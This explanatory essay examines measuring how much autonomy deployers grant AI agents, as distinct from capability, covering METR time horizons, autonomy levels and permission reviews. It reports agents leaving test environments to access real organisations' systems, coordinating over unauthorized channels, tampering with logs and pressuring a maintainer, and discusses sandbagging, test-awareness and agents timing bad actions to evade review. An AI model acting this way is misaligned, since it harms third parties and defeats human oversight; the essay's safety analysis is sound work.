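# Tracking how much autonomy AI agents are given, and not only what models can do

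## What a model can do and what it is allowed to do

Granted autonomy is how far the people who run an AI system let it act without their direction or approval, which is distinct from what the system is able to do. Suppose two firms use the same AI model to maintain their software. At the first, an engineer reads every command and approves or refuses it before it runs. The second firm gives the model passwords for the live customer database and the billing system and lets it work overnight, and nobody checks what it did until morning. The model would score the same on a capability test at either firm, but a mistaken command is more likely to run at the second, where nobody has to approve it first.

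Writers on AI risk use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop what AI systems do, at a scale that matters. The term covers losing control of many systems at once, or of a few in very consequential roles, but not a single incident at one firm. Most attempts to judge how close such a situation might be have measured what models can do. A second approach, which requires defining some terms, measures what people let them do.

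The developer is the company that trains a model. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the model to work and sets its permissions. Both firms above are deployers, and so is a developer that uses its own model in-house. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. A tool call is a single action that an agent takes through software, such as running code or sending a message. An agent's permissions are the actions the deployer has authorised it to take with its tools. At the second firm, these include changing billing records. A human checkpoint is a point at which a person must approve what the agent does, or has a real chance to review it. The first firm has a checkpoint before every command, and the second has none until morning.

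An agent's tools and its supervision can vary separately. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that has only a calculator and does sums in the background all day unsupervised, and compare it with one that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy, though it can do much less.

### Measuring a time horizon

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it because it is hard to tell from ordinary benchmark scores what real work a model can do.

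To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish it as fast as they can, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timing. Lee (2026) gives examples in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The easiest tasks, such as a factual question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. Speeding up a tool for testing trades by writing custom code for graphics chips takes about eight hours. One of the hardest tasks in the suite METR was using that spring, a control algorithm for a four-wheeled robot with slipping wheels, takes about 30 hours.

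Then the model attempts the same tasks. METR connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages the back-and-forth with them, and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it processes. Most scoring is automatic, though human reviewers check runs in which the model may have cheated its way to a pass. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

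P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, so h is the time horizon.

The 50% success rate that defines a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the odds on a single task can be very different. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many tasks near its horizon, then, a model will nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, and a deployer may not know which.

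In METR's latest figures, from 20 November 2026, the longest time horizon of a public model is about 27 hours, measured on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling every seven months.

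The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human timings as exactly known, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours.

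Equal proportional gains in time horizon are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

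Long tasks are also scarce. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR's estimate of about 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee reports, because the model was solving some of the hardest problems in the suite. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The November tasks were a response to this, but such tasks are expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and that person must be available for about a month of work.

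The measure is still useful despite these problems. Whichever correction is applied, models that could do about an hour's work in early 2025 have successors that can do more than a working day's. Problems arise when people use the number for a different purpose.

### What the number leaves out

A 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human. METR states explicitly on its page that it does not mean 27 hours of unsupervised work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon is therefore a different quantity from how long agents actually work alone, which matters for Anthropic's attempt to compare the two.

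The test conditions also differ from the second firm's night shift in ways that matter for control. The agent works in an environment METR set up for the test, so a wrong command lowers the score but doesn't damage anyone's billing records. No supervisor interrupts halfway through, so the score doesn't show whether a supervisor would have caught the error. The tester also decides what tools the agent has, and the test can't show whether a bank or a hospital would provide the same ones.

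METR acknowledges a related gap. Its tasks are self-contained and well specified, which makes them "cleaner" than most paid work, and its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Lee adds that real tasks depend on other people, that goals shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the job was done well. The November update began to address this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These additions make the test a better measure of ability, but it still doesn't account for the engineer at the first firm.

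METR has also begun to study propensity, meaning what a model is likely to do in practice rather than what it can do. According to METR's *Progress Report December–February* (2026), the main obstacle is that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested and behave better when they do. Work on propensity would fill a serious gap in capability testing, but it would not show what a firm allows a model to do. That also affects the risk, since a model with a slight tendency to delete things is a nuisance at the first firm and possibly a disaster at the second.

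### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Developers have nonetheless built their safety frameworks largely around capability. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The company usually names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, tests each new model against it, and commits to particular safeguards for any model that crosses it. An early example is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023. According to Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, the policy borrowed the idea of biosafety levels from laboratories. Each AI Safety Level paired certain dangerous capabilities with measures for containing and deploying the model, and the leading models of the time were at level 2. The policy treated autonomy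 as a property of the model. Feng and colleagues note that it put systems with "low-level autonomous capabilities" in a class of "significantly higher risk".

This approach made practical sense because developers can test a model's capabilities before release, while they can still hold it back. They need little besides the model, and don't have to collect customer records or forecast what thousands of deployers will do. Morris and colleagues similarly argue for defining general AI by its potential rather than its deployment, since requiring deployment would bring in legal and social hurdles, along with ethical and safety concerns. The case for testing before release is even stronger for dangerous capabilities, because nobody should have to release a model to find out whether it can evade control.

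METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one use of this method, a pre-release evaluation of whether GPT-5 or its near successors posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. Testing the model alone was not quite enough, so METR also used automated review of GPT-5's reasoning to check that it was not deliberately underperforming, and asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist" to make METR more confident in its measurements. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists plans to extend this work with better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control.

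A capability test is most useful when the model fails it. If a model cannot carry out a dangerous task even with good tools and many attempts, broad permissions are unlikely to change that, and the developer need not know much about how customers will use it. A pass is less useful because it shows that the model could cause harm, but not whether anyone has given it the tools and permissions it would need to do so.

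### Autonomy as a separate choice

The idea that autonomy is a choice, and not just a by-product of ability, is older than the current generation of agents. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind are known for their levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Their paper, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, grades systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks. It also contains a second scale, which has had less attention, with six levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person does everything. AI then becomes a tool, a consultant that acts only when asked, a collaborator on equal terms, an expert that leads while a person gives guidance, and finally a fully autonomous agent.

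The scales of capability and autonomy are loosely linked. For each level of autonomy, Morris and colleagues estimate how capable a system must be before that way of working is possible or likely to succeed. AI as a collaborator becomes possible with the weakest grade of general system and likely with the next one up. They write that greater capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them," so designers and users still have to choose. Even if fully self-driving cars existed, for example, people might still use an ordinary car to teach a learner, to hold a driving test, or because bad weather had stopped the sensors from working. Morris and colleagues conclude that capability and the mode of use together give a better basis for assessing risk than capability alone.

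Feng and colleagues separate capability from autonomy further by holding the model, its tools, its environment and the user's request fixed, and varying only the user's role. In their example, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. In the most restricted version, the user plans the research and opens the sources, while the agent offers search terms and summaries. In a freer version, the agent draws up the plan and carries it out, consulting the user along the way. Both versions would get the same score on any capability benchmark. Feng and colleagues write for people who build agents, but a deployer who can switch approvals on or off makes the same kind of choice. The deployer can err either way, by tightly restricting a very able model or by giving a poor one too much freedom.

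Current measurements do not yet reflect this distinction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the levels of AGI as a first step and offers a cognitive framework for measuring progress in systems' capabilities.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how closely autonomy and control are tied. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) holds that people give up more control as a system becomes more autonomous. Morris and colleagues agree instead with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman that a high degree of automation can coexist with a high degree of human control. The second firm's case suggests that both views have merit. The firm has given up a good deal of control, but it could let the agent work alone for the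 same twelve hours on a copy of the database, with every change logged and an engineer's sign-off required before anything reached the live system. An engineer could then discard any overnight mistake in the morning.

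## The argument that risk depends on delegation

Of the two firms described earlier, the one that lets its agent work unsupervised overnight runs the greater risk, although both use the same model. The general argument behind that judgement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent does serious harm only through consequential actions that nobody checks in time.
2. Deployers decide how many such actions there are.
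3. That number can change while the model stays the same.
4. Capability scores alone therefore misjudge the risk.

Consequential actions here are those that are difficult or impossible to undo, such as deleting a customer's records. Delegating means giving an agent work along with the authority to take such actions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a review of 40 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely, makes a version of the argument that risk depends on delegation. It says that as agents gain tools, people become less able to monitor and correct them, and that this risk grows with the degree of autonomy people grant.

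If the premises are true, the same capability score is compatible with very different levels of risk, so the score alone isn't enough to determine the risk. But the premises don't show that delegation matters more than capability, since someone could accept all three and still think that capability accounts for most of the risk.

### Testing the premises

The premise about unchecked actions fits a real difference between agents and chatbots. A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, as Li and colleagues point out, but nobody can filter an email that an agent has already sent. Checking an action beforehand can prevent the harm. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran cybersecurity tests in which an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. The agent invented online identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer.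 *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the maintainer, not the people running the agent, spotted the attempt and refused the code, and that the UK institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

People also approve harmful actions. A reviewer who clicks through four hundred requests in a day hasn't really checked most of them, and an agent may mislead the reviewer. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into giving them wider permissions. So the premise holds only if "check" means that someone had a real chance to notice the problem and stop it. With that definition, the premise is hard to deny, but such checks are hard to measure because a log of approvals doesn't show which requests the reviewer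 thought about.

The premise that deployers decide how much to delegate is weaker. It fits the two firms, since each chose its own arrangements. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which nobody decided to give the model the access it had. In each, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test built by an outside partner. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In one case, IST reports, the model reasoned that its next step would be a genuine attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Its code ran on fifteen systems belonging to people unconnected with the test.

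The premise could still hold if we count mistakes as decisions. The number of unchecked actions would then depend on how the deployer set the system up, intentionally or not. This is reasonable, but it means that anyone measuring delegation has to look at the access an agent actually has, because a record of the permissions Anthropic intended to give would have shown no internet access.

The same incidents are good evidence that the number can change while the model stays the same, because the configuration determined whether the model's actions had consequences. If the connection had been closed, as everyone intended, the model could have tried the same things without reaching an outside organisation. Such cases seem to be rare in Anthropic's records. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that this search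 flagged, and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

Adding a safety score for the model to its capability scores does not yet work well as a substitute for studying deployers. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Random rankings would agree at least that well about 94% of the time. Four benchmarks are a small sample, and they test different risks, so some disagreement is natural. Still, a deployer who picked the "safest" model on one benchmark would have little reason to expect it to come first on another.

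### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much delegation could matter. Suppose that an agent takes N actions a day, that a fraction p of them are seriously wrong, and that nobody checks a fraction u. If the checks catch every error they cover, and errors are as common among checked actions as among unchecked ones, then:

expected unchecked failures per day = N × p × u

| Illustrative case | Actions a day (N) | Seriously wrong (p) | Unchecked share (u) | Expected unchecked failures a day |
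|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, close review | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Original model, light review | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Better model, light review | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.09 |

The original model produces one unchecked failure about every 20 days under close review and nearly one a day under light review. The better model errs a tenth as often, and its deployer, perhaps for that reason, stops checking most of its work. The expected number of unchecked failures still rises from 0.05 to 0.09 a day, a factor of 1.8. The error rate would have to fall 18-fold to cancel out the change in review, or 180-fold if the deployer also gave the better model ten times as much work.

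### Where the formula fails

The result depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch every serious error in the actions they check. If they catch only 80%, the original model's failures under close review rise from 0.05 to 0.24 a day, while the better model's failures under light review barely change, at 0.092. The better model with less supervision is then safer. In this example, switching to the better model and loosening review increases failures only if reviewers catch more than about 96% of serious errors. Someone who thinks human approval is mostly a formality should therefore worry less about removing it and more about the error rate.

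The error rate may also differ between checked and unchecked actions. A sensible deployer has a person check the riskiest actions. If the 10% of actions that are checked contain 80% of the serious errors, and the reviewer catches them all, the original model produces 0.2 unchecked failures a day under light review, not 0.9. An agent that misbehaves on purpose can instead make errors more common among unchecked actions. If it can tell which actions will go unchecked, it can save its one bad action a day for those. Even close review leaves 500 unchecked actions a day, so the agent would have many opportunities. The expected number of unchecked failures is then one a day whether the unchecked share is 5% or 90%, and a measure of delegation would be falsely reassuring.

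Errors can also come in clusters. An average of 0.9 failures a day could mean one failure on most days, or ninety on a single day every hundred days. The formula gives the same result for both, but a firm that can quickly repair one corrupted account may not survive ninety at once. Clusters are likely when many copies of one model share the same flaw, and worse when the copies communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined such a case after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. A summary of the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. They ran in separate environments but coordinated through an unauthorized channel, and some of their efforts went into trying to tamper with logs. Because they coordinated, it would be badly wrong to treat them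 as 1,200 independent chances of error.

Finally, the formula counts failures without weighing them. Stix and colleagues sort losses of control by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to interrupt). Their lowest category is "deviations", which cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. They rank events that people can contain only with difficulty, and perhaps at great cost, above deviations, and put human extinction at the top. A firm could have a deviation every day for years without approaching loss of control in the sense used here. There could also be a small chance of something much worse even when the expected number of failures is lower.

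The calculation is still useful because it shows that supervision can fall faster than error rates improve, and which quantities someone would have to measure. But it is a poor estimate of catastrophic risk, where rare, deliberate and connected failures matter most.

### Hazards in the whole control structure

Safety engineers faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. Many traditional methods look for the part that broke, but some accidents happen even though no part broke. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, accounts for these accidents by treating a system and the people in it as a control structure. A controller gives commands to a process and gets feedback from it, and an accident happens when the controller fails to keep the process within safe limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the matching procedure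 for finding how that could happen. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts both to systems that contain AI.

The firm with the unsupervised night shift could apply STPA's four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses to avoid, such as wrong bills going out to customers, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as unreviewed changes to live data. Second, the analyst draws the control structure, in which the engineer is the controller, the agent is part of the process under control, the stop command is one of the controls, and the activity log provides the feedback. Third, the analyst asks how each control could go wrong. Someone might fail to use it when it is needed, use it when it isn't, use it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. Fourth, the analyst looks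 for the causes of these failures. At this firm, the stop command comes hours late because the log goes to an engineer who is asleep.

In that story, the agent may have worked as its developer trained it to. The log was accurate, and the stop command would have worked. Barrett and colleagues emphasise that losses can occur even when every component behaves as intended. They expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent where AI acts much faster than its human controllers. A capability test examines only one component, so it can't find a gap between the log and the engineer.

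This supports the delegation argument, but mostly by analogy. STPA has found hazards in other industries that less structured methods missed. But Barrett and colleagues worked through only one simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI, and they considered it only during operation. They left out systems with several interacting agents, did not compare their framework with rival methods, and did not try to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They say it is an open question whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people.

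Some of their findings also complicate the argument. In one of their scenarios, an AI has its own goals and obeys a command only when it doesn't interfere with them. An attentive engineer could then press stop to no effect, because the fault lies in the model. Barrett and colleagues also list dependence on valuable AI among the causes of inadequate control. A firm that can no longer bill its customers without the agent may hesitate to switch it off. The premise about unchecked actions doesn't cover this gradual loss of control, because each action leading to it might pass a careful review.

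### The case for putting capability first

The delegation argument is weakest when agents do things that nobody permitted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on an internal cybersecurity exercise left their isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Any record of the agents' permissions that week would have described them as confined to the test environment. IST puts the intrusion at roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. OpenAI calls the suit meritless but acknowledges that the breach was serious.

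According to OpenAI's disclosure, as IST relays it, earlier models had met the same barrier and given up, which strongly supports the capability-first side. The weakness in the barrier was not new, so the difference lay in the models. The newer ones were perhaps more able, or perhaps more persistent. This reverses the two-firm comparison, because the permissions stayed the same while the models changed, and the number of unchecked actions rose from none to thousands.

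A defender of the delegation argument can reply that the setting mattered too. IST finds three conditions common to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute: some safety classifiers (filters meant to block misuse) were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. All three concern how people set up and supervised the tests. Live monitoring might have cut a four-day intrusion to an hour. This reply is fair, but it implies that the deployer's choices had this effect only because the models could exploit them. IST leaves open whether the leading developers' models have crossed a shared capability threshold.

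Another good argument for the capability-first side is that delegation can increase faster than capability. A deployer can turn on auto-approve, which lets an agent act without asking each time, in a few seconds, and a large company can do it for thousands of employees with one policy change. A new model usually takes much longer to train and test. Low delegation today is therefore weak evidence that delegation will be low next month, particularly where there is a deployment overhang, meaning that a model could handle much more autonomy than people give it. A survey of permissions would show a jump only after agents already had the access.

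Stix and colleagues propose a framework for managing loss-of-control risk that covers an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. They expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI in higher-stakes settings and with broader access. They argue that this will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have the ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it, and either have the access they would need or could get it for themselves. The trigger might be a model with the wrong goals or a plain malfunction. If they are right, researchers can judge how quickly this state is approaching by tracking delegation, and how bad it could be by measuring capability.

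Capability thresholds can give a warning while there is still time to act on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July 2026 were low. But METR also thinks the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. These findings are consistent because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

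The most direct evidence that limited capability has kept risk low comes from a second METR review, which concerns the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, causes a catastrophe. The main argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do damage without anyone noticing, and only later turns to the safeguards that would limit the harm from a misaligned model. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of what it would take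 to rule out misalignment with confidence.

This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Even so, outside evaluators with access to unpublished material concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely because of the model, not the arrangements around it. They would have had much less reason for reassurance if they had looked only at permissions and monitoring.

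Limited capability may not keep models safe for long, however. METR's time horizons are currently growing roughly tenfold a year. Covert capabilities will probably grow too, though not necessarily at the same rate. As models improve, safety will have to depend less on their limited capability and more on the safeguards that Jurkovic and colleagues trusted less. So although the review supports putting capability first, it also gives a reason to start measuring supervision and permissions before they become the main protection.

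### What delegation can change

The argument holds in a narrower form. Capability limits what could go wrong. A model that can't find or exploit a weakness in its test environment won't break out of it, even if its deployer is careless. Within that limit, delegation affects how often something goes wrong and where it can happen. The same faulty command might run monthly or nightly, on a copy of the billing records or the live ones, and at one firm or ten thousand.

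The argument also assumes that deployers decide how many actions go unchecked, which is true only while the agent cannot get around its restrictions or does not try to. This was the case for the earlier OpenAI models that gave up when they met the barrier, but not for the ones that reached Hugging Face. A deployer's record of what its agents are allowed to do is therefore good evidence of what they can affect only if someone has also tested whether they can break out.

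## Recording the authority an agent is given

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes ExxonMobil's AI system for repairing gaps in the live sensor readings that its data platform collects from drilling. When an engineer asks the system to find and fix gaps, a supervising agent passes the work to specialised agents. One locates the gap, another reads the logs to find the cause, and another starts a backfill job, which reloads the missing data. The main danger, according to the paper, is that a careless backfill job can corrupt other systems that use the same data.

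Someone can assess how much authority the company has given this system from its design and settings, before anyone watches it work. Researchers have proposed at least four methods for doing this, and the methods would not all give the same rating.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues propose a review that starts with the deployment context, meaning the environment a system works in and the job it does there. Mistakes by an AI system that transliterates archive documents for the military matter far less than mistakes by a targeting system, though both work in a military environment. A context is high-stakes if people can reasonably expect a malfunction to have severe effects, and if the context is complex and leaves little time to respond, so that one failure can set off others. Their initial list of high-stakes contexts contains critical national infrastructure,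 the military, and AI research and development. They would refuse a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. In every context, reviewers should also work out how a failure could spread to connected systems, including those that contain no AI.

Reviewers then examine the agent's affordances (the tools, resources and connections through which it can affect the world) and its permissions. Access to a social media site is an affordance, but the agent may lack permission to post there. Reviewers ask whether the task needs each affordance, what else the agent could do with it, and how permissions could narrow it. They keep permissions to the minimum the task requires and weigh the benefit of each one against the oversight people give up.

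The worked example is an agent that manages someone's email. It would have access to the mail system, the calendar, the internet and the user's files, with permission to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. Reviewers would remove internet access, which the agent doesn't need for writing replies, and permission to delete, because archiving tidies the inbox just as well and the user can undo it. They would then narrow the remaining access. Because the agent could attach any file on the computer to an outgoing email, they might restrict it to one folder or have the user approve each email. They might also let it see when the user is busy, but not why. They would repeat the review if a more capable model took over or the inbox began to receive more confidential mail.

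Stix and colleagues say a framework built on capabilities would be ideal, but they don't think policymakers could use one yet. Researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need to cause loss of control, including whether it would have to be able to copy itself. They also disagree about which smaller abilities make up each capability and how much of each would be dangerous. Companies' thresholds also measure different things. In the 2025 policies that Stix and colleagues compare, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work, while Google DeepMind's was whether a model had substantially sped up AI progress. There is also no agreed way to assess several capabilities in combination. A deployer can remove an email agent's internet access without settling any of these questions. Apollo Research's *The Loss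 of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, therefore recommends making the review a standard part of AI risk assessment.

This is a good argument for starting now, but the review still depends partly on knowing what the system can do. Its checklist includes what undesirable behaviour an affordance would unlock, given the system's capabilities, and whether the system could manipulate people into granting it more affordances. A reviewer who doesn't know those capabilities has to guess the answers. The review also produces a list of restrictions rather than a rating. A list is fine for approving one deployment, but it makes it hard to tell whether a company's agents have more authority this year than last.

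### Five levels by the user's role

Feng and colleagues rate agents by the role left to the user, and they classify some products from mid-2025 as examples.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | Control the agent must have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves | Microsoft Copilot |
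| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Either can hand work to the other, and both see progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice | Ways for the user to give detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential step | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set | Devin |
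| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. When writing a research report, a level 3 agent may ask the user what the report should be like, while a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it.

The user in this scheme can also be another AI. At ExxonMobil, the supervising agent is the user of the agent that starts backfill jobs. An agent in that position could be at level 1, meaning it does nothing without an instruction, even in a system where no person gives instructions. Anyone using the levels to track loss of control would therefore need to rate the whole system by the role it leaves to people.

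*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 prominent agents and found that many products span several. In one chat product, ordinary chat could be at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. Business platforms for building agents were typically at level 1 or 2 while an employee designed the agent, but often at levels 3 to 5 once the agent was running and an incoming email could trigger it. HubSpot's platform requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. A level therefore describes one configuration of a product, which a customer can change. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did no experimental testing, so they could not confirm that the agents behaved as described.

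Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to give the levels some official weight. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer would be an outside body, perhaps a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would supply a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case.

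A change to the agent's specifications or environment can void the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent might need approval. The developer would then have to apply again, though a minor update could go through faster. This rule is sensible, but it might be hard to apply. The developer holds the certificate, but the deployer often decides which tools and passwords the agent gets, and could void the certificate without knowing it exists.

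Another problem is that the proposed test for choosing an agent's level partly measures its ability. The tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then with a user who only approves or refuses, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent succeeds often enough. The level depends on the least user involvement the agent needs to pass. A weak agent built to run alone may fail until someone helps it, and so get a lower level than its design implies. A better model could then raise the level without any change to the approval settings, even though the scheme is meant to separate autonomy from capability.

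### Inspecting the code

An assessor can avoid that problem by not running the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score the software that connects a model to tools and routes its inputs and outputs. They tried this on AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building systems of agents.

The method scores each attribute of an agent's impact and oversight as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Impact depends on the agent's actions and its environment. An agent that can only converse gets the lowest score for actions, one with a fixed set of tools gets the middle score, and one that can run code gets the highest, because code can do almost anything. An agent gets the middle score for environment if it runs in a container, a closed-off space from which it can't directly alter the computer it runs on. Tighter limits on things like internet access and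 memory lower the score, and running without a container raises it.

Oversight has three attributes: how the agents' interactions are arranged, whether a person is in the loop, and whether anyone can see what the system is doing. Much of the scoring depends on a few lines of code. For example, AutoGen has a setting called "human_input_mode", which is "always" if the agent seeks human input after every step, "terminate" if it consults a person only about when to stop, and "never" if it doesn't wait for human input.

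Three researchers scored ten applications for autonomy. Eight could run code, seven had unconstrained environments, and seven never consulted a person. Five of the ten had the highest score on all three counts. These included platforms on which users build their own agents, so the scores reflect what the software allows, not how most people use it. The paper's discussion of visibility conflicts with its scores, but none of the ten was scored at the highest level of autonomy on this measure, because all kept at least some logs.

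The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But kappa was only 0.30 on actions, partly because developers add their own tools or use other frameworks alongside AutoGen. This is a serious limitation, since most assessors would first want to know what an agent can do.

Human involvement is also harder to judge from code than it seems. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one agent consults a person but the agents that carry out the work do not. Yet the raters gave GraphRAG the lowest autonomy score for human involvement and Dream Team the highest. The scores may differ because the person is the main source of input in one application and only a fallback in the other, but a single score doesn't show this. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it doesn't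 capture how users and agents interact.

The method is attractive because it is safe, needs few resources, and might work for thousands of agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) shows that part of it is possible at that scale, by classifying 177,436 publicly available tools according to what they let an agent do. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026, measured by downloads. These figures track what the tools make possible, not what agents are permitted to do. Stein gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has a mode that skips permission requests. A count of tools wouldn't show whether anyone had turned that mode on.

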